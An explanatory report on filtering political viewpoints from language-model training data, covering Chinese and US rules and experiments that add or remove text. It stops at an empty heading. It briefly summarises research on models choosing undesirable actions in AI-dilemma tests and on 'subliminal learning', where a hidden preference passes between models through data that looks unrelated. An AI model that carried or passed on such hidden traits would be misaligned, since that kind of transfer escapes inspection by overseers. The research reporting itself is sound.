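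A model's stated confidence may not show whether it is applying a category as the developer defines it. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) studied nine models that labelled toxic language. When the researchers supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the models' labels changed but their stated confidence did not fall. Adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors.

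Results from more recent models are somewhat encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with three doctoral students on tasks from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook, agreement rose among the students and between the students and most of the recent models, so capable models do respond to clearer definitions. Two of the smaller models did worse with the new codebook, which was longer. Shuffled definitions are also a harsh test, since a model has to use ordinary words against their usual meanings.

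Agreement between models and people does not show that the labels are correct, because both could be reacting to a party's name. Nakamura and colleagues also found that the models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that had divided the students as on texts that had not. A developer could therefore run several models and send the documents they disagree on to human readers, which should work better than relying on any one model's stated confidence.

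### Comparing the three methods

Lists, classifiers and human readers fail in different ways.

| | Keyword or source list | Classifier | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 documents | A tiny fraction of a classifier's | About 24 hours on one graphics processor | About 1,700 hours at a minute each, or 11,000 at the STANCEPOL rate |
| Consistency | Same result every time | Fairly stable for one model and prompt, but can change with either | Varies with the policy, the codebook and the labeller |
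| Transparency | Anyone can read the list, if the developer publishes it | A developer can publish the prompt, but the reason for a particular label is hard to establish | Labellers can explain their decisions, if someone records them |
| Typical error | Flags text that mentions a term without arguing for anything, and misses arguments in everyday words | Treats opinions as neutral, and relies too heavily on names | Carelessness, and judgements shaped by the labeller's own politics |

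The classifier column describes large language models such as Qwen and Gemma. Smaller classifiers need much less compute, but the two that Ceron and colleagues trained for this task had F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.59, compared with 0.73 for their pair of large models.

Most filtering systems combine methods, starting with the one that needs the least compute. Ngo and colleagues ran a blocklist before scoring trigger phrases. Volf and Simko recommend detecting political text first, because a classifier that must choose between left, centre and right cannot correctly label non-political text such as a recipe.

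A first step of this kind can improve precision considerably. In the example of a million documents, of which 40,000 are left-leaning, suppose a detector that needs little compute passes on 100,000 documents, including 90% of the left-leaning ones. The classifier then receives 36,000 left-leaning documents and 64,000 others. With a recall of 0.59, it finds 21,240 of the left-leaning documents. The others are mostly political, so we can assume that it wrongly labels 8% of them, as it did with news. That makes 5,120 mistakes and a precision of 81%. The classifier also has only a tenth as many documents to process.

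Using two steps lowers recall. The detector misses 10% of the left-leaning documents and the classifier misses 41% of the rest, so together they find only 53%. Each further step that can rule out a document will usually lower recall again. If the detector is better at recognising one side's arguments as political, it will add to any imbalance that the classifier creates.

People review documents after the classifier has labeled them, and they can read only a small fraction. If the classifier flagged about 6% of the Olmo pool, the same share as in Dolma 3, it would flag about 580 million web documents. Reading 1% of those at a minute each would take 54 years of full-time work, so the classifier's label is final for nearly all of them.

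## What happened when governments wrote political criteria into rules?

China and the United States have both written political requirements for language models into official documents. The Chinese documents require developers to filter their training data, and they set numerical limits on what may remain. The American documents apply only to models that federal agencies buy, and they mostly concern the models' outputs and what vendors must disclose.

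### China's list of prohibited content

China set out its working rules in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, a national technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Companies follow it to carry out the safety assessment they submit when registering a generative AI service for the public in mainland China.

An appendix lists 31 risks that can arise in training data or in a model's output. Eight are classed as violating "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming "the image of the state", undermining social stability and promoting extremism, along with violence and pornography. Another nine are kinds of discrimination, including by gender, belief, region or occupation. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual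 rights such as defamation, and content too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive services such as medical advice.

A separate national standard deals only with training data. The draft from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), repeats 29 of the 31 risks, leaving out the two about sensitive services. SAMR issued the final version on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. As of that December, CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, had not seen a full public copy.

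The final text is now public in Chinese, hosted by the news service MLex as SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's summary, *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, lists a duty to record where data came from, which the draft also contained. The numerical limits may have changed after the draft, so the figures below describe the 2024 documents.

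### Sources and keywords

The TC260 document sets a number for most steps of filtering.

| Step | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Reject any source with more than 5% prohibited content |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 terms, updated weekly, with 200 for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination |
| Classifiers | Cover all 31 risks |
| Human check | Read at least 4,000 random samples, of which at least 96% must be clean |
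| Automated check | Scan a random 10% of the corpus or more, of which at least 98% must be clean |

Developers must check a source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If prohibited content appears on 60 of a news site's 1,000 pages, the developer has to leave out all 1,000. If it appears on 50, the site passes, and later filters have to find those pages. But the document does not define how large a source is. If the developer collected the same site as part of a ready-made set of 100,000 pages, those 60 pages would be only 0.06% of the set.

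The keyword minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500 terms, so developers choose the subjects of the other 7,500 themselves. Two of the minimums are for catch-all entries. A developer should have 200 keywords for "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" and 100 for "other types of discriminatory content", but has to guess what those keywords should be about.

The keyword numbers in the TC260 document are recommendations. The draft standard on training data would make the minimums for each risk compulsory, but would still only recommend the total of 10,000 keywords and the weekly updates. Weekly updates are most useful when the list is also used to screen what users type. Providers must take measures such as suspending service when a user enters prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The updates help less with pretraining, because a keyword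 added after training cannot remove a document the model has already learned from.

### How much prohibited text can pass

TC260 tells developers to filter out "all" illegal and unhealthy information, but its final checks allow some to remain. In the human check, up to 160 of the 4,000 samples (4%) may contain one of the 31 risks. If each sample is one document, 4% of a billion-document corpus would be 40 million documents. Reading the 4,000 samples at a minute each would take about 67 hours.

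A sample of 4,000 documents is large enough to measure the share with prohibited content fairly well. A corpus where that share was exactly 4% would pass about half the time, and one where it was 5% would almost never pass.

The automated check looks stricter because it tolerates only 2%, but it counts only the documents that the keywords and classifiers flag. If they caught every prohibited document, a billion-document corpus could pass with no more than about 20 million. But if 4% of the documents were prohibited and the software found half of them, with no false positives, it would flag 2% of the corpus, and the corpus would pass with all 40 million prohibited documents still in it.

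The developer supplies the classifier, and the document sets no minimum accuracy for it. The check is therefore easier to pass with a classifier that misses much of what it should flag, and harder to pass with one that has many false positives. If the classifier flagged 3% of clean documents, even an entirely clean corpus would fail.

A 4% limit may also require little filtering when the unwanted view is already rare. Ceron and colleagues reported shares of 3.84% left-leaning and 2.17% right-leaning documents for Olmo 3. If an American regulator copied the human check and applied it to either side alone, a corpus with those shares would probably pass without deletions. The 2% limit would require the developer to remove about half of the left-leaning documents but less than a tenth of the right-leaning ones.

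### What harms the image of the state?

Some entries in the Chinese list describe what a text argues for, such as separatism or terrorism, and labellers could treat these much like a stance criterion. Other entries describe an effect, such as harming the state's image or undermining social stability, which a labeller cannot determine by reading the text. An accurate report of a mining disaster may take no position on the government and still damage the state's image. A Marxist student's essay on exploited factory workers might also damage it, as might a free-market economist's case for breaking up state companies.

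Suppose two people correctly apply the 96% threshold to the same sample of 4,000 documents. They agree that 120 contain prohibited content but disagree about another 100, which are accurate reports of industrial accidents. The person who accepts the reports finds 97% of the sample clean and passes the corpus, while the person who rejects them counts 220 failures, finds 94.5% clean and fails it.

The government decides such a dispute. A company may assess itself or hire an outside agency, and its legal representative must sign the report, but the government's "main oversight department" can also use the TC260 document as a reference for judging how safe a service is. The department can read the list more broadly than the company did, so a cautious company has a reason to delete anything doubtful.

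The rules for a model's answers also penalise refusing too often. Developers must write one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoided Chinese politics altogether would fail.

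Many critics of Chinese censorship would accept parts of the list. CSET notes that other countries also recognise some of the risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. A defender could add that the sampling rules, unlike most content rules, specify how much checking developers should do. But the translators' introduction to SAMR's draft describes the draft's idea of safety as including censorship of material that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

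It is uncertain how far companies comply. CSET doubts that Chinese developers will follow the standards closely while rushing to release new models. It raised the same doubt about the stricter measures in SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard that grew out of the TC260 document.

That standard also seems to give the list of risks a weaker status. In 2024, TC260 labelled its list "normative", which means binding. The contents page of the Chinese original, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels both the list and the assessment methods "informative", the usual term for guidance. But requirements elsewhere in the standard could still refer to them.

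### The American order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), in July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

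DEI is the only dogma the order names. Its description of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex and incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order gives no example from the right, so an agency would have to decide whether Christian nationalism, for instance, is a dogma too. The description would make a poor filter criterion, because critics of these concepts discuss them as much as supporters do.

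But the order covers only what the government buys, and it does not require anyone to filter a corpus. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it requires the guidance for agencies to avoid "over-prescription". Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by being open about a model's ideological judgements, for example by disclosing its evaluations or system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question).

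The word "intentionally" also affects how the order would apply to training data. A developer whose model leans left or right because the web does has not obviously encoded a judgement on purpose, but one who deletes left-wing or right-wing documents has made a deliberate choice. A viewpoint filter could therefore breach the order it was meant to satisfy, although the developer might argue that the filter corrected an existing slant, or might tell users about the filter.

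### What vendors have to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-26-04 to explain how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), as the memorandum is titled, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

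For some uses, such as a public-facing chatbot, an agency may ask the vendor for more information. This can include anything done in pretraining or post-training that affects the accuracy of outputs, the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that compare answers to paired political prompts.

The memorandum does not require a vendor to filter training data or to reveal whether it has done so. A summary of the data might mention a political filter, but a vendor can supply a summary of the model instead, and Vought notes that few vendors produce every type of summary. An agency could therefore follow the memorandum without learning which documents a developer had removed.

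Agencies should treat the disclosure requirements as essential terms of the contract, so that they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays for taking the model out of service. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

### How a ban on partisan training data came and went

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Its first draft, in March 2026, named DEI as an example of a prohibited dogma and required contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that their models complied. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, the second draft dropped the reference to DEI but made the duty stricter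 by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance.

GSA published the second draft on 17 June 2026 in the notice *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (91 Fed. Reg. 36559) and invited comments until 3 August. Under the main provision, quoted in the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), contractors "must not intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs through methods such as "training data selection", fine-tuning or system prompts.

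This draft came closer than any other American text to regulating a training corpus, and it would have restricted political filtering. A contractor who removed pro-union pages to make a model more conservative, or pro-life pages to make it more progressive, would have risked breaking the rule. The draft would also have required the model to be neutral. If ordinary web text made a model lean to one side, its developer might have felt pressure to remove some of that text and then had to show that the removal was not partisan.

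Contractors complained that they could not tell what the rule meant. Lawyers writing in JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* had already asked how GSA defined "ideological dogmas" and "ideological judgments" in the March draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026, FedScoop) reports that the June draft drew more than 75 comments. A coalition of contractors objected that companies which only operate someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir similarly objected to responsibility for other companies' models and asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely.

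Other critics wanted narrower changes. BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" to follow the principles. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other advocacy organisations in urging GSA to remove the principles because they were ill-defined.

GSA conceded much of this in September. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, the final clause replaced the neutrality rules with a single requirement that contractors use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want factual information. The requirement covers training but does not ban partisan data selection.

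The final clause is vaguer about the government's own powers. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. They may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. A contractor no longer has to promise neutrality, but an agency can still stop using a model over content the agency considers ideological.

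Reactions were mixed. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the removal of most references to the principles, which she considered unworkable both technically and in contracts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could label content ideological and use that label to refuse to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse, although an administration could still interpret "objectivity" to suit its agenda.

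The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment, so the wording could change again.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon has kept the two principles that GSA mostly dropped. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent procurement officials three templates on 20 October 2026. The first helps officials choose which documents to request, the second sets out what bidders must submit, and the third supplies contract language. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the order and the memorandum is mandatory, but officials can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

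The templates also set out what happens when someone objects to an output. According to MeriTalk, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an apparent violation. The two sides can then argue over whether a particular answer, such as a chatbot's reply about immigration, is slanted, which is easier than arguing over millions of documents in a corpus. But one answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general, and the Pentagon and the contractor may still disagree about what neutrality requires.

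### Comparing the two approaches

The Chinese rules reach much further, applying to any generative AI service for the public in mainland China. Under the American rules, a company can train an openly socialist or openly nationalist model and sell it to anyone except the federal government. The order's stated reason for this narrower approach is that the government, as a buyer, has a duty not to purchase models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. That principle is reasonable for any government, but the order looks less neutral because it names only a left-wing ideology.

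The American texts are also much less exact. They set no limit on slanted documents or slanted answers, which the order justifies as a way to leave vendors free to comply in different ways. Vague rules also spare officials from publishing a list of forbidden opinions. But they let officials decide case by case what counts as ideological, and one administration may decide differently from the next. McSherry wants requirements that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public can understand.

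Numerical limits alone would not meet that demand. A Chinese developer knows that 160 of 4,000 samples may fail, but not whether a report of a mining disaster counts as a failure. An American rule that limited "ideological content" to 4% of answers would have the same weakness. In both countries, developers have to predict how officials will judge a disputed text or answer.

GSA's contract clause requires contractors to disclose whether anyone has modified or configured a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements, MeriTalk reports. If a developer had filtered a model's training data to satisfy the Chinese government, a contractor offering that model to an American agency would probably have to disclose the filtering.

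## Does removing political text change what a model says?

China's rules on training data and GSA's abandoned ban on partisan data selection both assume that training text affects a model's political answers. Experiments in which researchers added political text support that assumption. But nobody has published an experiment in which researchers removed one political viewpoint from a pretraining corpus, trained a model on the rest, and compared its answers with those of a model trained on the full corpus. In the closest experiments, researchers removed other kinds of text, and the results suggest that filtering works better on facts than on opinions.

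### Models and corpora with similar politics

Besides classifying documents, Ceron and colleagues checked whether models take the same political stances as the text they learned from. They scored each corpus on each of their eight policies:

score = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of sampled documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. A corpus scores 1 if every document that takes a side supports the policy, and −1 if every one opposes it.

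The researchers scored the models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, paired each wording with 12 sets of instructions and collected 30 answers to each combination. That made 2,160 answers per statement, enough to tell whether a model's answers were consistent or depended on the wording.

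They then calculated Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no such relationship. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, r averaged 0.88. Four of the pairings were:

| Model | Training data | r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after the first stage of post-training | Instruction data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
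| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The intervals are wide because each r is calculated from only eight points, one per policy. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, and its true correlation could be zero.

Even with more policies, these correlations would be hard to interpret, because the pretraining corpora resemble each other. Their stance scores have an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably match Olmo's corpus about as well as Falcon's own. The results may only mean that models trained on English web text share its politics.

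A developer who deleted half the documents supporting immigration limits, or half of those opposing them, also could not use r to estimate how far a model's answers would move. If all of a model's stances were half as strong as those in its corpus, r would still be 1. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as "associative rather than causal" and leave experiments that change the data to future work.

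Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) used more data points in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, which covers 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, they searched five corpora by keyword and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. The answers of two assistants built on earlier Olmo models correlated with the ratings for their own pretraining corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, correlations that high are unlikely to be due to chance, but even the higher one leaves about 60% of the variation in the model's answers unexplained (1 − 0.63²).

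Xu and colleagues also found correlations with corpora that a model may not have trained on. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data, but the model's answers correlated with three of the five corpora. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with any of them. Ceron and colleagues' highest correlation involved post-training data, whereas Xu and colleagues found no significant link with such data. The two teams studied different models and asked different questions, so both findings could be right.

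### What happens when researchers add political text

Researchers can establish cause by changing the training data. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), an early experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news and Reddit posts from the left, the centre and the right. On a questionnaire, the models generally moved towards the politics of the added text, but most shifts were small. Neither model could reliably answer a direct question, so the researchers inferred opinions from how each one filled in or continued a sentence.

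Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a similar experiment with propaganda. They searched CulturaX, an open corpus of web text, for wording from 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. About 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX overlapped heavily with these articles. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

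The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta that had seen relatively little Chinese. They gave separate copies one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- random web pages, leaving out documents from the first two sets

Each copy then received standard post-training in English. The researchers asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared each answer with the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, the new answer should be more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it was more favourable almost 80% of the time.

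Some answers changed completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

This is good evidence that political text can cause political answers, but it does not show that removing the same text would have an equal and opposite effect. The 80% figure measures how often the new answer was more favourable, and some of the differences may have been slight. The scripted articles also came at the end of pretraining, not mixed with other text, and in a language the model handled poorly. In a large corpus, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how a commercial model would behave if it had never been trained on state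 media.

Scripted propaganda also differs from most partisan writing. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal of text, repeats the same phrases and uses a language that is scarce in the training data. American conservatives and progressives publish a great deal, but they write in English and word their arguments in many ways.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits the experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with only about half the time on other subjects. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, the less free the press, the more a model's local-language answers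 favoured the government compared with its English answers (a correlation of −0.89). State media could explain this, but so could differences between what ordinary people write in each language.

### What happens when researchers remove knowledge

The best evidence that removal can work comes from research on weapons. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of a corpus and trained models from scratch on the rest. These models showed much less knowledge of that biology than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. They were also resistant to learning it during further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

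Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with and one without text that a classifier had linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. They found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

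Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score was a poor guide to how well its filter would work. One classifier scored best on artificial test documents, with an F1 of 0.96. But when the researchers added it as a second step after the classifier they eventually chose, the combined filter slightly increased the model's dangerous knowledge. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Political classifiers tested on news could have the same problem.

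### What happens when researchers remove examples of behaviour

A political slant is more like a habit than a body of facts, so the experiment by Tice and colleagues is a closer comparison. They trained some models on a corpus with discussion of artificial intelligence filtered out, and others on the unfiltered corpus plus artificial documents about AI systems facing difficult choices. The systems behaved well in one version of these documents and badly in another. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text and matched the first set of test questions but not the second.

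| Training data | Undesirable choices, first set | Undesirable choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Corpus without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary corpus plus examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary corpus plus examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Removing text changed the models' choices considerably, but adding good examples changed them much more. Doing both had about the same effect as adding the good examples alone.

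The benefit also persisted after both models went through the same post-training. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included the good examples made undesirable choices 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations, so the model had little to guide it either way. Many of the added documents, by contrast, showed a system considering the harmful option and explained why it chose the other one.

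If political opinions work the same way, a developer who wants a model to oppose a higher minimum wage or limits on immigration would achieve more by adding arguments against the policy than by deleting arguments for it. But the comparison is limited because the researchers tested how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave, which is narrower than its views on public policy. They also used fairly small models and trained each version only once.

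### The nearest case of removing a viewpoint

The Latvian company Tilde removed a political viewpoint, or something close to it, from the training data for its model of 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). Its researchers excluded websites that the European Union or national regulators had banned for spreading Russian state propaganda. A program then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics, and the researchers deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. Deleting these topics removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

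Bergmanis and colleagues justify this by citing Russian law, under which public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison. Russian text about the war therefore mostly gives the state's view. Still, the second step filtered by topic regardless of stance, so it would have deleted an exile's essay against the invasion along with an editorial praising it.

Nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers. The team considered it too expensive to train a second model without the filter, and they did not test for safety or political bias. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

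A large developer could afford a smaller experiment. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computation on an H100, a type of processor common in AI research. The developer could train one such model on a whole corpus, a second without arguments for fewer immigrants, and a third without arguments for more. A fourth model, trained after removing the same number of documents at random, would show how much of any change came from having less text.

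### Why an opinion can survive when facts do not

A model that has never read about a virus has to guess on a test about it, and will get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Questions about political opinions have no equivalent baseline score. If a developer deletes every argument about the minimum wage, the model will still give some answer when a user asks whether to raise it. That answer will depend on related text, such as reports about rents, profiles of small businesses and arguments about trade unions. If that text leans to one side, the answer may lean the same way.

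A model can also infer a missing opinion from related text more easily than a missing fact. General writing about medicine won't reveal the exact conditions for growing a particular virus. But Converse observed that politically active people tend to hold opinions in packages, so a model trained on their views on taxes and unions can often predict their views on wages. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the whole package, which means returning to a criterion as vague as "left-wing" or "right-wing".

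Political attitudes are also harder to isolate than dangerous biology, which comes from a small part of a corpus. Political attitudes appear in news, history, sermons, novels and comments on cooking videos. Tice and colleagues filtered text about artificial intelligence, which is easier to find because it has a distinctive vocabulary that a blocklist can match.

### How a removed view can return

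Some documents will get past any filter. Suppose 1% of the 9.7 billion web documents in the Olmo pool argue for fewer immigrants. Even a filter with 99% recall, far better than current political classifiers achieve, would miss 970,000 of them. That is about 150 times the number of scripted articles that changed Llama 2's answers. However, documents scattered through a corpus should have less influence than the same number concentrated at the end of training.

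Filtering by source would miss many documents too. Only 12% of the web documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news website, and a list of official outlets would miss most of the rest. A developer who filters only English text also leaves the same views in other languages. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on scripted articles in Chinese, its answers became more favourable to China in Japanese as well, and to some extent in English.

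Text that takes no side can also convey a view through what it covers, as the imagined websites that reported only crimes by immigrants or only police violence did. Waight and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. State-controlled news that the government had not scripted also made Llama 2 more favourable to the government, though less so than scripted articles did. Random Chinese web pages had a weaker effect in the same direction. Those pages may have included undetected propaganda, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of neutral text.

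Text from other language models is another source. The web now contains a lot of chatbot text, and developers often use one model to write training material for the next. Much of this text expresses opinions openly, and a filter is as likely to find them there as in human writing.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pick up a preference from training data that doesn't express it. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers and discarded any list that contained anything else. A second model trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. A filter that looks for opinions about owls would not have found any in the lists.

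The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model, or a near match, and generally did not appear otherwise. The researchers used further training on a small dataset rather than pretraining, and they tested preferences and harmful behaviour, not party politics. A developer should therefore worry most about using a slanted model to write training data for another version of the same model. Training on lists of numbers from a rival's chatbot is unlikely to transfer its political slant, though training on its essays could easily do so.

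Post-training can also reintroduce a view that filtering removed. In Olmo 3's instruction data, the political documents leaned further left than those in the pretraining corpora, and Ceron and colleagues found significantly stronger stances on five of the eight policies. A developer who removed left-wing text only from the pretraining data would leave this material in. The same would apply to right-wing text if a model's post-training data leaned right.

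Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a pretraining filter does not control what the search returns, so a model can still read text that was removed from its training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that giving models such articles to consult can make their answers differ more between languages. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all routinely relied on foreign state-owned media.

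### Grok and Arya

Elon Musk's plan to retrain Grok on a rewritten corpus looked like a chance to see political filtering at full scale. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, Musk wrote that adjusting its instructions had not been enough because the base model contained bad material. He added that the next version would train on far more selective data than the whole internet.

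About a year later, the Washington Post put political questions to six models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often each one gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
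| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning ones more often than purely right-leaning ones. So did Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on Christian values and conservative principles. The differences between some models are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions, which would put Grok and Claude only one answer apart.

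Other tests place Grok further to the right. In Forum AI's study, which asked more than 3,100 questions about the news, Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of the other three chatbots favoured the left. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that Grok was the only one that had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. These results can all be correct, because a model could oppose the death penalty when asked about it directly and still slant its account of an election to the right.

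xAI has not disclosed what Grok 4.3 trained on, so the Washington Post's test cannot establish whether filtering failed. The company may never have carried out Musk's plan. It may have removed left-wing text and found that the model's answers hardly changed. Or the removal may have worked, and Grok would have given left-leaning answers 60% of the time without it. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require comparing Grok with a version trained on the unfiltered data. Gab has not disclosed Arya's training data either, so Arya's result is equally hard to interpret.

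The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their answers. This is plausible, but nobody outside xAI can check it. The Decoder also notes that Grok took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's own, and infers that someone adjusted the model on that subject. If so, post-training or a written instruction seems more likely than filtering the corpus, because either could change answers on one topic without sorting billions of documents.

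## What else changes when a viewpoint is removed?

A political filter may delete text associated with the subjects, dialects and professions that tend to go with the unwanted view. It may also make the model worse at recognising, explaining or answering that view, or change how the model behaves on unrelated matters. Audits of existing filters show that they delete text unevenly, although none of those filters was political. The evidence for lost ability comes from experiments with toxic text, and the evidence for changed behaviour comes from training on small added datasets, so both apply to political filtering only by analogy.

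### Places, professions and dialects

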